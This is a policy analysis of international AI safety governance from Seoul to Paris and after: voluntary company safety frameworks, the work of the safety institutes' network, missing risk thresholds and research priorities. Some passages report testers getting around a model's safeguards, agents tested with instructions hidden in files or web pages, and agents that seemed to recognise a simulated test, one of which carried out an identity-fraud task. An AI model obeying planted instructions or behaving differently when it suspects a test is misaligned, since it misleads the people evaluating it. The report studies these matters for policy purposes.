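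A rival could set its threshold much higher, at a model that helps a trained team invent a new pathogen, and it too would have kept the promise. Companies were to choose their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but no government had to approve the result. The text does require thresholds clear enough that someone could assess whether a model has crossed them, but it doesn't limit how high they can be.

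The fourth clause brought back something like the "gate" from the second of Bletchley's eight deferred policies, with the company judging its own evidence. The last clause is weaker because a developer could satisfy it by writing that no outsiders are involved.

Brookings found the commitments less specific than the promises the White House had earlier obtained from American developers, for example on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and labelling AI-generated content. The Seoul text covers both, but only in a sentence on general good practice. It goes further than the White House promises on thresholds, which Brookings thought could lead to a harmonised approach worldwide.

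### Why a summit date can work as a deadline

No company faced a fine for missing the deadline, but missing it would be noticeable. The same date applied to every signatory, and no company could move it. Ministers, journalists and competitors would all be in Paris, asking whether companies had met it. In the UK government's announcement, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said his company looked forward to discussing its framework there "alongside other companies".

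Publishing a framework also suited a deadline because the document is public, so anyone can quickly check whether a company has published one. The promise of model access made at Bletchley had no date, and because access happens in private, outsiders could not check it as easily.

A summit deadline does much more to get a document published than to make it good, since a short, vague framework can meet the deadline as easily as a careful one. The pressure also fades after the summit unless there is another deadline, which the yearly reports would have set. Follow-up also depends on whether the next host cares about safety, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reported that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris.

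Another weakness of the ministers' deadline on thresholds was that 27 countries and the EU shared the task. If no proposals appeared, each could reasonably say it had been waiting for the others. Naming two or three governments to write a first draft would have been easy, and journalists would have known whom to ask about it.

Some supporters of the commitments saw them as a first step towards law. Bengio said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that they laid the foundation for it. A journalist asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

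### The safety institutes meet in San Francisco

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network of institutes at Seoul. CSIS pointed out that its founding text, the Statement of Intent, set no specific goals or ways of working. Its membership was also unsettled. The first members included the EU and eight of the ten countries that had signed the Statement, but not the other two, Germany and Italy. Kenya was also a first member, although it had not signed.

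The institutes were small. CSIS put a typical budget at around $10 million a year, compared with about £50 million for the UK's institute. It estimated that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. CSIS advised them to do a few projects well, and to treat their first meeting and the Paris summit as deadlines for results. The Atlantic Council (2024), another Washington think tank, wanted them to start with ways of measuring models' performance and risks. Experts had not yet agreed on what red-teaming an AI system involved.

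The first meeting opened in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The members adopted a mission statement describing the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a forum for technical experts. They chose four areas of work, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* Network fact sheet:

- research on AI safety
- good practice in testing models
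- common approaches, for example to interpreting test results
- inclusion of countries at all stages of development, and sharing of information

The US institute, part of the standards agency NIST, became the first chair. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. (The individual pledges add up to that figure only if one counts a single year of Korea's four-year programme.)

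The fact sheet mentions two roadmaps. Members would discuss one for the work up to Paris "and beyond" and collect ideas for another on aligning their risk assessments. The Network's later public accounts of its work, from December 2025 and 2026, do not mention either.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed a short *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which the EU's AI Office coordinated with the UK. It lists six qualities an assessment should have: it should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Actionable" mattered most for the thresholds due in Paris. The institutes explained that an assessor can decide in advance how much risk is tolerable and tie each level of risk to particular safeguards. They proposed no levels, and each member kept the "flexibility" to assess risks in its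 own way.

The US and UK institutes, both members of the Network, had carried out the most demanding test discussed that week. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and, as TIME reported, found that testers could routinely get around its safeguards. This resembles the third step of the invented twelve-country plan, in which a home institute and a foreign one test the same unreleased model. The two governments were able to test jointly because they trusted each other and had a willing company. TIME also reported doubts about the future of the US institute after Donald Trump's election victory that month, and noted China's absence from the Network.

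### Three joint tests

The institutes ran their first joint test, a pilot, before the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it and used Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it hallucinated, or made up facts, when answering questions about material supplied to it. NIST reported that small differences in how testers set up a test, or in how engineers had optimised the model to run efficiently, could change the results.

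The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards held in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and both people and an AI model graded the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends that evaluators test several grading models, and several wordings and languages for the grading instructions, before relying on any of them. Singapore and Japan announced the first report on 11 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025). That was the last day of the Paris summit, so the summit date had acted as a deadline for the institutes too.

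In July 2025 the Network published its third and most ambitious exercise, on AI agents. The UK led a strand on cyberattacks, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore strand in detail. The institutes took tasks from public test sets and rewrote questions as orders, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me". They built simulated tools for the agents to use and translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, giving 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a set of messages when one contained a password.

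Singapore ran the main tests on two unnamed models, and people from the participating institutes graded each agent's actions. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the earlier exercise, which tested different models in conversations, some pass rates reached about 99%.

The remaining cases were not all dangerous behavior, since an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some tasks, could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once and said that the scores were not the main point.

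The grading results are more worrying for anyone planning shared thresholds. Two other AI models graded the same work and disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually more lenient. One wrote that an agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Institutes would like to automate grading because human grading is slow, but two governments that rely on different AI graders could disagree on whether a model had crossed the same threshold.

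Some agents also appeared to realise that they were in a simulation, which Bengio and colleagues found models increasingly do. One agent was asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. It did so and described the task as an exercise.

The listed participants did not share the work evenly. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the published records of all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the accompanying tools for the third exercise, but the records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada's absence means that national income cannot fully explain who ran the models. The records also do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. The United States took no part in the third exercise,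 and by November 2026 Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise.

Smaller projects have continued. The Singaporean and Korean institutes ran their own follow-up because agents had struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers five kinds of leak and 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

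### From safety to measurement

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept its ten members, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. Ministers now presented the work mainly as a way to build trust, so that more people and businesses would use AI.

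The new name suits what the members had been doing, since all three exercises were mostly about how to test. The points they agreed on in San Diego, published in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, are also about method. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are.

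The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. This matters for thresholds because a government cannot use a score of 70% on a biology test to decide when to act until someone has explained what a person could do with a model that scores 70%.

The UK also promised more detailed guidance for later in 2026, and the Network delivered it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that members marked the completion of their first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine-learning conference. The document advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. The practice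 of setting work for the next meeting therefore continued, on a technical subject and with a clear owner.

### The Seoul tasks and the six questions

The Seoul method looks best on the fourth of the six questions, because it produced a date that everyone understood.

| Question | Company frameworks | Governments' risk thresholds | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep severe risks within limits | Agree when a risk is severe | Improve the science of testing |
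| Steps in order | Publish, then follow | None | No published sequence |
| Who does it | Each company | 27 countries and the EU, with no lead | Lead institutes for each exercise |
| By when | Paris summit | Before the Paris summit | Often the next meeting |
| Trigger | Thresholds the company chooses | None | None |
| Who checks | Nobody appointed | Nobody appointed | The members themselves |

The tasks also had no set order. It would have made sense for the scientists to finish their report first, for governments to use it to agree where severe risk begins, and for companies to then build the agreed thresholds into their frameworks. But the deadlines set at Seoul made all three due at the same summit. A company drafting its framework in late 2024 had only the interim scientific report and no obligation to wait for governments, so it had to choose its own thresholds. Once twenty companies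 have published their own thresholds, each has a reason to resist a common standard.

Staggered dates would have helped, though nine months was probably too short for all three steps. A host could have asked for first drafts of the frameworks at Paris and revised versions at the following summit, after governments had made their proposals.

The institutes were the obvious candidates to check the frameworks, because they had technical staff and a side-by-side comparison would have needed no secret information. None of the Seoul texts gives them this task, and they had a reason not to volunteer for it. As long as access is voluntary, an institute that publicly rates a company's framework as poor may find it harder to get access to that company's next model.

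## What became of the deadlines at the Paris summit, 2025

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, when the work set at Seoul was due. The scientists had finished their report, and most of the companies had published safety frameworks. The governments produced no risk thresholds, and their joint statement did not mention their plan to set them.

### A wider agenda

France, with India as co-chair, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave much more time to investment and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission followed with a €200 billion fund. In a critical account for RUSI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.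 The new scientific report was relegated to a back room, and companies presented their safety frameworks at sessions that participants had hurriedly organised in hotels around the city.

Ministers and competitors were therefore less likely to question companies about their frameworks, which weakened the deadline.

Governments set out six priorities in the joint statement: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, work, the environment, and international cooperation. The Council of the EU had circulated the statement to member states beforehand. Some of the priorities came with new projects. Nine countries founded a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, a subject no earlier summit had discussed.

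The statement does not contain the phrase "frontier AI". In a short paragraph on trust and safety, the governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only specific risk they promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. The statement leaves out Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm and the dangerous capabilities that ministers named at Seoul.

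### Who signed, and two refusals

The French presidency's first list of signatories has 57 states (it includes Estonia twice), including China, India, Japan and all 27 members of the EU. Law Gazette counted 60 national governments, and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries, so a few probably signed late. Six of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the first list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

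The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, Law Gazette reported. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that Washington disliked wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI". According to RUSI, the Times had reported a day earlier that the Americans wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement refers to the UN and to energy use, so the Americans got at most one of the three omissions they wanted.

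Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest public indication of the American position. He told the summit he was not there to talk about AI safety, and warned that overregulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", BusinessCloud reported. Macron replied in the closing address that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that people would not trust AI without some regulation. Vance had already left by then, DW reported. The summit statement imposes no rules on developers, so a government opposed to regulation could have signed it without changing any policy. Its wording on inclusion and sustainability seems a more likely obstacle to signing than anything about safety.

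Britain objected that the text did too little. A government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street added that the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", and denied following the American lead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Five months later the minister Twycross (2025) gave a member of the House of Lords the spokesperson's two reasons in nearly the same words.

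The complaint about security was fair, because the statement contains nothing on the subject. But none of these explanations mentioned that the statement left out the shared thresholds the UK had announced at Seoul, which were an obvious example for the UK to cite.

*Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (Council of the EU, 2025) shows that the Council's secretariat asked EU ambassadors on 4 February to approve the text in writing. The two governments refused after that, when they had little chance of changing it.

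### No shared thresholds

Governments have not published a joint proposal on thresholds since Paris either. They may have exchanged drafts in private, but nobody has announced a result, a new deadline or a decision to stop. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, an American organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, had called international agreement on such red lines "vital" in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. Of the 27 countries that made the promise, 21 appear on the first list of signatories in Paris.

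A first draft would not have needed to start from nothing, since companies had begun to write thresholds of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets out the definitions in force that December. Here are four of those that cover biological weapons:

| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it |
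| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat, with more help than the tools of 2021 could give |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause more severe harm than they could without generative AI |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Develop a weapon |

The companies largely agree about whom to worry about, but they differ on what to compare a new model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as technology improves. If a company instead compared each model with whatever was already on the market, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any one model crossing the threshold. Officials could have chosen one baseline for all companies.

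They would then have had to decide how much help is too much. Anthropic's threshold is "significant" help and OpenAI's is "meaningful" assistance, and neither definition includes a number. This is hard, technical work, but a few institutes could have drafted two or three options in nine months. Getting Washington to accept one after January 2025 would have been much harder, and even a good draft might have failed.

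### Sixteen companies on deadline day

The Midas Project, an American watchdog, followed the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, and gave a letter grade for the quality of its policy and, where there was evidence, its practice. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 had fallen short on at least one component. Six of these ten received an F, and the other four had partly kept the promise. The remaining six companies had met every component.

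Meeting every component did not earn a high grade. The best was a B-, for Anthropic, and the tracker found vague thresholds even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are one small organisation's opinion, but anyone can check which documents exist. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from about March 2025, shows twelve frameworks, ten from original signatories and two from Nvidia and Magic, which had joined days before the summit. Eight signatories had not published one:

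- 01.ai, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai, all from China
- Inflection AI
- Mistral AI
- the Technology Innovation Institute
- IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices
- Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices

xAI shows how little it took to get onto the list. It published a draft on 10 February, the day of the deadline, and then missed its own date for a final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May. The next version came out in August.

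METR counted the same twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, and Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still found only twelve the following September. None of the Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That was disappointing because Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noticed strong similarities between a Chinese set of industry commitments and the Seoul text, and hoped for further convergence in Paris.

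### What the frameworks were worth

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks' quality is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using methods that others had already adopted.

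No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used noncommittal language, such as saying they "may consider" pausing development. In February 2025 Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is following its framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Only a few companies, including Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission a third-party review.

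Companies have since revised their frameworks, and when they changed an existing commitment, they usually loosened it. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

Readers who relied on the companies' own accounts of what had changed would have missed much of this. By Zhu's strict measure, those accounts did not properly identify 64% of the material changes, and weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but in the same revision it dropped the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Language models did much of the study's coding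 and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Companies have retreated most from the pledge to stop. The Seoul text made no exception for what competitors were doing. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies. Some had made a pause conditional on their competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

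The companies have a serious argument for this change. A developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. The same risk is also the best argument for thresholds agreed by governments, which could have applied to every developer.

### From promise to law

The promise to publish a safety framework has lasted better than the promises inside the frameworks, because legislators took it up. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but the duties still apply to companies that don't sign. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

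AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that three American states have also passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law take effect in 2027. The table compares two of these laws with the Seoul text and the EU code.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | February 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
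| Who has to write a framework | Companies that signed | Companies that signed | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

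California made the biggest change. A large developer there must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. Legislators had weakened the bill after industry lobbying, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Some commitments are also very hard to break, such as a promise to "consider" a pause, and Stelling and colleagues add that it's legally unclear what would count as a violation.

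New York's law covers large developers with revenue above $500 million, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that they must register by 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will learn less than officials do.

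These rules only partly replace the missing thresholds. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk. But each company still decides which capabilities make catastrophic harm too likely.

Zhu's figures so far don't show that legal force has made the frameworks vaguer, which is a worry because precise promises are easier to enforce. Weakening made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions before California's law took effect and 72% afterwards. This is weak evidence either way, because there were only three revisions before the law and five after.

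Governments still have to build ways to check companies' claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), co-written by Cuéllar, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The same month, the state was still announcing next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

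### How much the summits caused

The Paris deadline did not prompt three of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul commitments drew on these three. The deadline probably did influence most of the other nine. Over half of the twelve companies announced their frameworks in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). xAI published on the day of the deadline, and new companies stopped appearing on the list soon afterwards. If the practice had been spreading without the deadline, a few of the eight companies still without frameworks should have followed.

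The largest developers would have needed a framework soon anyway. For a company like Microsoft or Amazon, the summit brought publication forward by perhaps six to eleven months. It may have made more difference to smaller companies such as Cohere, which were under less pressure from the new laws.

Efforts to pass such laws began before the Seoul summit. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, including its provision for codes of practice, in March 2024. California legislators had introduced an earlier bill requiring safety protocols that February, though the governor vetoed it. The summits added a dozen working examples of safety frameworks, and it's much easier to require something of a whole industry when most of its leaders already do it. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), California's legislators wrote that major developers had already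 made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough.

### Was breadth worth the price?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the Paris summit had departed from the purpose of the series, which was to build agreement on the risks of frontier AI. Other bodies, including the UN and the G20, were already working on AI's wider effects on society. He wanted work on safety and security to continue in a separate process, partly because the United States might accept a narrow effort more readily than broad regulation.

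The case for France's approach is that most countries have no frontier developer and little reason to attend a meeting about other countries' models, but they do care about jobs, energy and access to the technology. China, which had stayed out of the Seoul texts, signed in Paris. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, presented the text as building on Bletchley and Seoul, so at least one government that had joined all three saw no break.

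The signatures support this case less than the total suggests. Of the 57 states on the first list, 35 had not been among the 28 at Bletchley, but 21 of those are EU members, and the EU had represented them there. The other 14 include Kazakhstan, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand. Their participation matters because people there will use frontier models too. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and the UK, which had the best-funded safety institute, did not sign this time. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which had a much narrower agenda.

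The broad agenda did not require governments to drop the thresholds either. At Bletchley, a smaller group had issued its own statement on testing alongside the declaration everybody signed. Paris also had side agreements, and the UK joined those on sustainability and cybersecurity while refusing to sign the main text. The 21 countries that had made the Seoul promise and also signed the Paris statement could have added a side agreement on thresholds.

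## Assessing where countries should work together

In September 2023 the UK promised an assessment of the most important areas for international cooperation, and a single roundtable at the Bletchley summit produced three priorities. Scientists have since done much of the groundwork for a better assessment by describing the risks of frontier AI, listing the research needed and studying what rival countries could safely share. Governments still have no list of joint actions ranked by importance.

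### What an assessment would have to establish

To decide whether a problem belongs near the top of such a list, an assessor would need to answer four questions about it:

- How severe could the harm be, and how likely is it?
- Does the harm, or its cause, cross borders?
- Could one country deal with it alone?
- Can rivals work on it together without giving away an advantage?

Severity is hard to judge because the best-documented harms are not always the worst. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-generated scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common they are. Other risks, such as losing control of an AI system, are more uncertain but could be much worse. An assessor can defensibly rank risks by the strength of the evidence, which puts scams first, or by the worst plausible outcome, which puts loss of control first, but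 has to choose one rule and state it.

A country can handle some cross-border risks by itself. Attackers abroad may use AI to find flaws in its power grid, for example, but it can fix many of those flaws without help. It can do much less about a foreign developer that publishes the weights of a model able to help make a pathogen, so the case for international action is stronger for the second risk.

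Rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who takes part in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, said that mutual interest had kept it going for seven years. Both countries worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. But sharing these concerns doesn't mean they agree on what to discuss. Edelman's colleague Ryan Hass called the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for.

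### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared account of the science of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two shorter updates in autumn 2025 and the second full edition in February 2026.

More than 30 people write the report. Specialists comment on early drafts. The consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers accept comments "where appropriate", so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot block it, whereas a diplomat negotiating a summit declaration usually can.

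The second edition covers eight risks in three groups:

- malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control
- systemic risks: effects on jobs and on human autonomy

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The later edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier and to complement a new UN panel with a wider remit.

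The report by Bengio and colleagues is the best single source governments have on severity. It found, for example, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. It also used research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to set out scenarios in which AI progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up dramatically. A five-year plan written for one of these scenarios could be badly wrong for another, which is a good reason to tie actions to triggers as well as dates.

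The report makes no policy recommendations, and its expert panel gives only technical feedback. Politicians can therefore take from it what suits them, as two ministers did in their forewords to the second edition. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote mainly about trust, adoption and prosperity. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw linked safety to fair access to computing power and data. He also singled out "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises a particular safeguard if a model has a particular ability. Neither minister said which of the eight risks countries should tackle together first.

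### What rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) address the fourth question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They begin with an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if the other had them.

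Chinese and American AI researchers already cooperate. In 2017, China overtook the UK as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have done much less together. Their main agreement, from November 2024, was to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could speed up the development of dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then consider these risks in four areas of work.

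| Area | Example | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Checks a claim that the other side has already made, so reveals little that is new | Inspectors may see a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A common standard for reporting incidents | Writes down what everybody knows already | Countries may bend the standard to suit themselves |
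| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Spreads the cost | A partner may use it to build something harmful |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous capabilities | Lets countries use each other's results | Testers may learn how to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they did not advise against cooperating on the latter two. They left the benefits of cooperation for others to study, so their assessment is not enough to set priorities. A government can learn from it what the drawbacks of a joint project might be, but not how much danger the project would remove.

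An assessment needs to consider the proposed form of cooperation as well as the danger. Two rival governments might both fear a model that could break into a power grid's control systems without human help. One official might propose that they agree on how to test for this ability, and another that each let the other's AI safety institute test its unreleased models. Both proposals address the same danger, so the questions about severity, borders and acting alone have the same answers for each. Only the answer to the question about rivals differs. The entries for agreed methods and the risk of tampering with a model come from Bucknall and colleagues, and the rest extends their reasoning.

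| Possible cost | Agree on how to test | Let the rival test unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI everywhere | Unlikely, though developers may chase a high score | Unlikely |
| Helps the rival catch up | Possible, if the method includes techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | Likely, because testers can study a better model at work |
| Exposes other secrets | Likely for cyberattacks, unlikely for false or biased answers | Likely, including how the host protects its systems |
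| Gives the rival an opening to do harm | Limited | Serious, because a tester could tamper with the model or steal it |

Agreed methods clearly have fewer downsides than access, but they also achieve less, since either government could run the agreed test, dislike the result and not disclose it. Access would show each government what it is facing. An assessor who looked only at the downsides of cooperating would always choose methods, even when the benefits of access outweighed its downsides.

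Governments could sensibly agree on testing methods first, leaving out anything specific to real power grids, and then each test their own country's models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on verifiable audits, which let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. If such audits worked, a rival would get some of the assurance that access to the model provides without needing that access.

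Bucknall and colleagues also say rivals can review the science together. They cite the interim safety report of May 2024, which 30 countries supported, including the United States and China. Even this kind of cooperation is less secure than it looked, since the second edition's list of 29 countries that nominated experts includes China but not the United States. American companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, still commented on the draft.

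### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety research the world needs most. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out the result in three areas:

- risk assessment: finding out how severe and how likely a harm is, for example by testing whether a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks
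- development: specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking that it does
- control: monitoring a system after release and stepping in when it misbehaves

A committee of eight wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and earlier research agendas. Its members included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds, in writing and in person, until it reflected what the committee called "broad consensus". Contributors took part as individuals, so they didn't need a ministry or employer to approve the wording. This made agreement much easier than at a summit, but it also means that the text doesn't commit any government or company to act.

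Its most useful idea is the "area of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors lose little by sharing. Song and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. Their first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. Governments had missed their Paris deadline for these thresholds ten weeks earlier.

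The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with 13 countries represented. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience includes fixing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report covers managing the risks of AI agents. The 2025 contributors included Chinese academics but nobody from a large Chinese technology company, while the 2026 list includes people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency.

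The 2026 text comes closer than any other scientific document to telling governments what to do. It sorts research needs by seven policy areas:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and abusive images
- mental health and consumer protection
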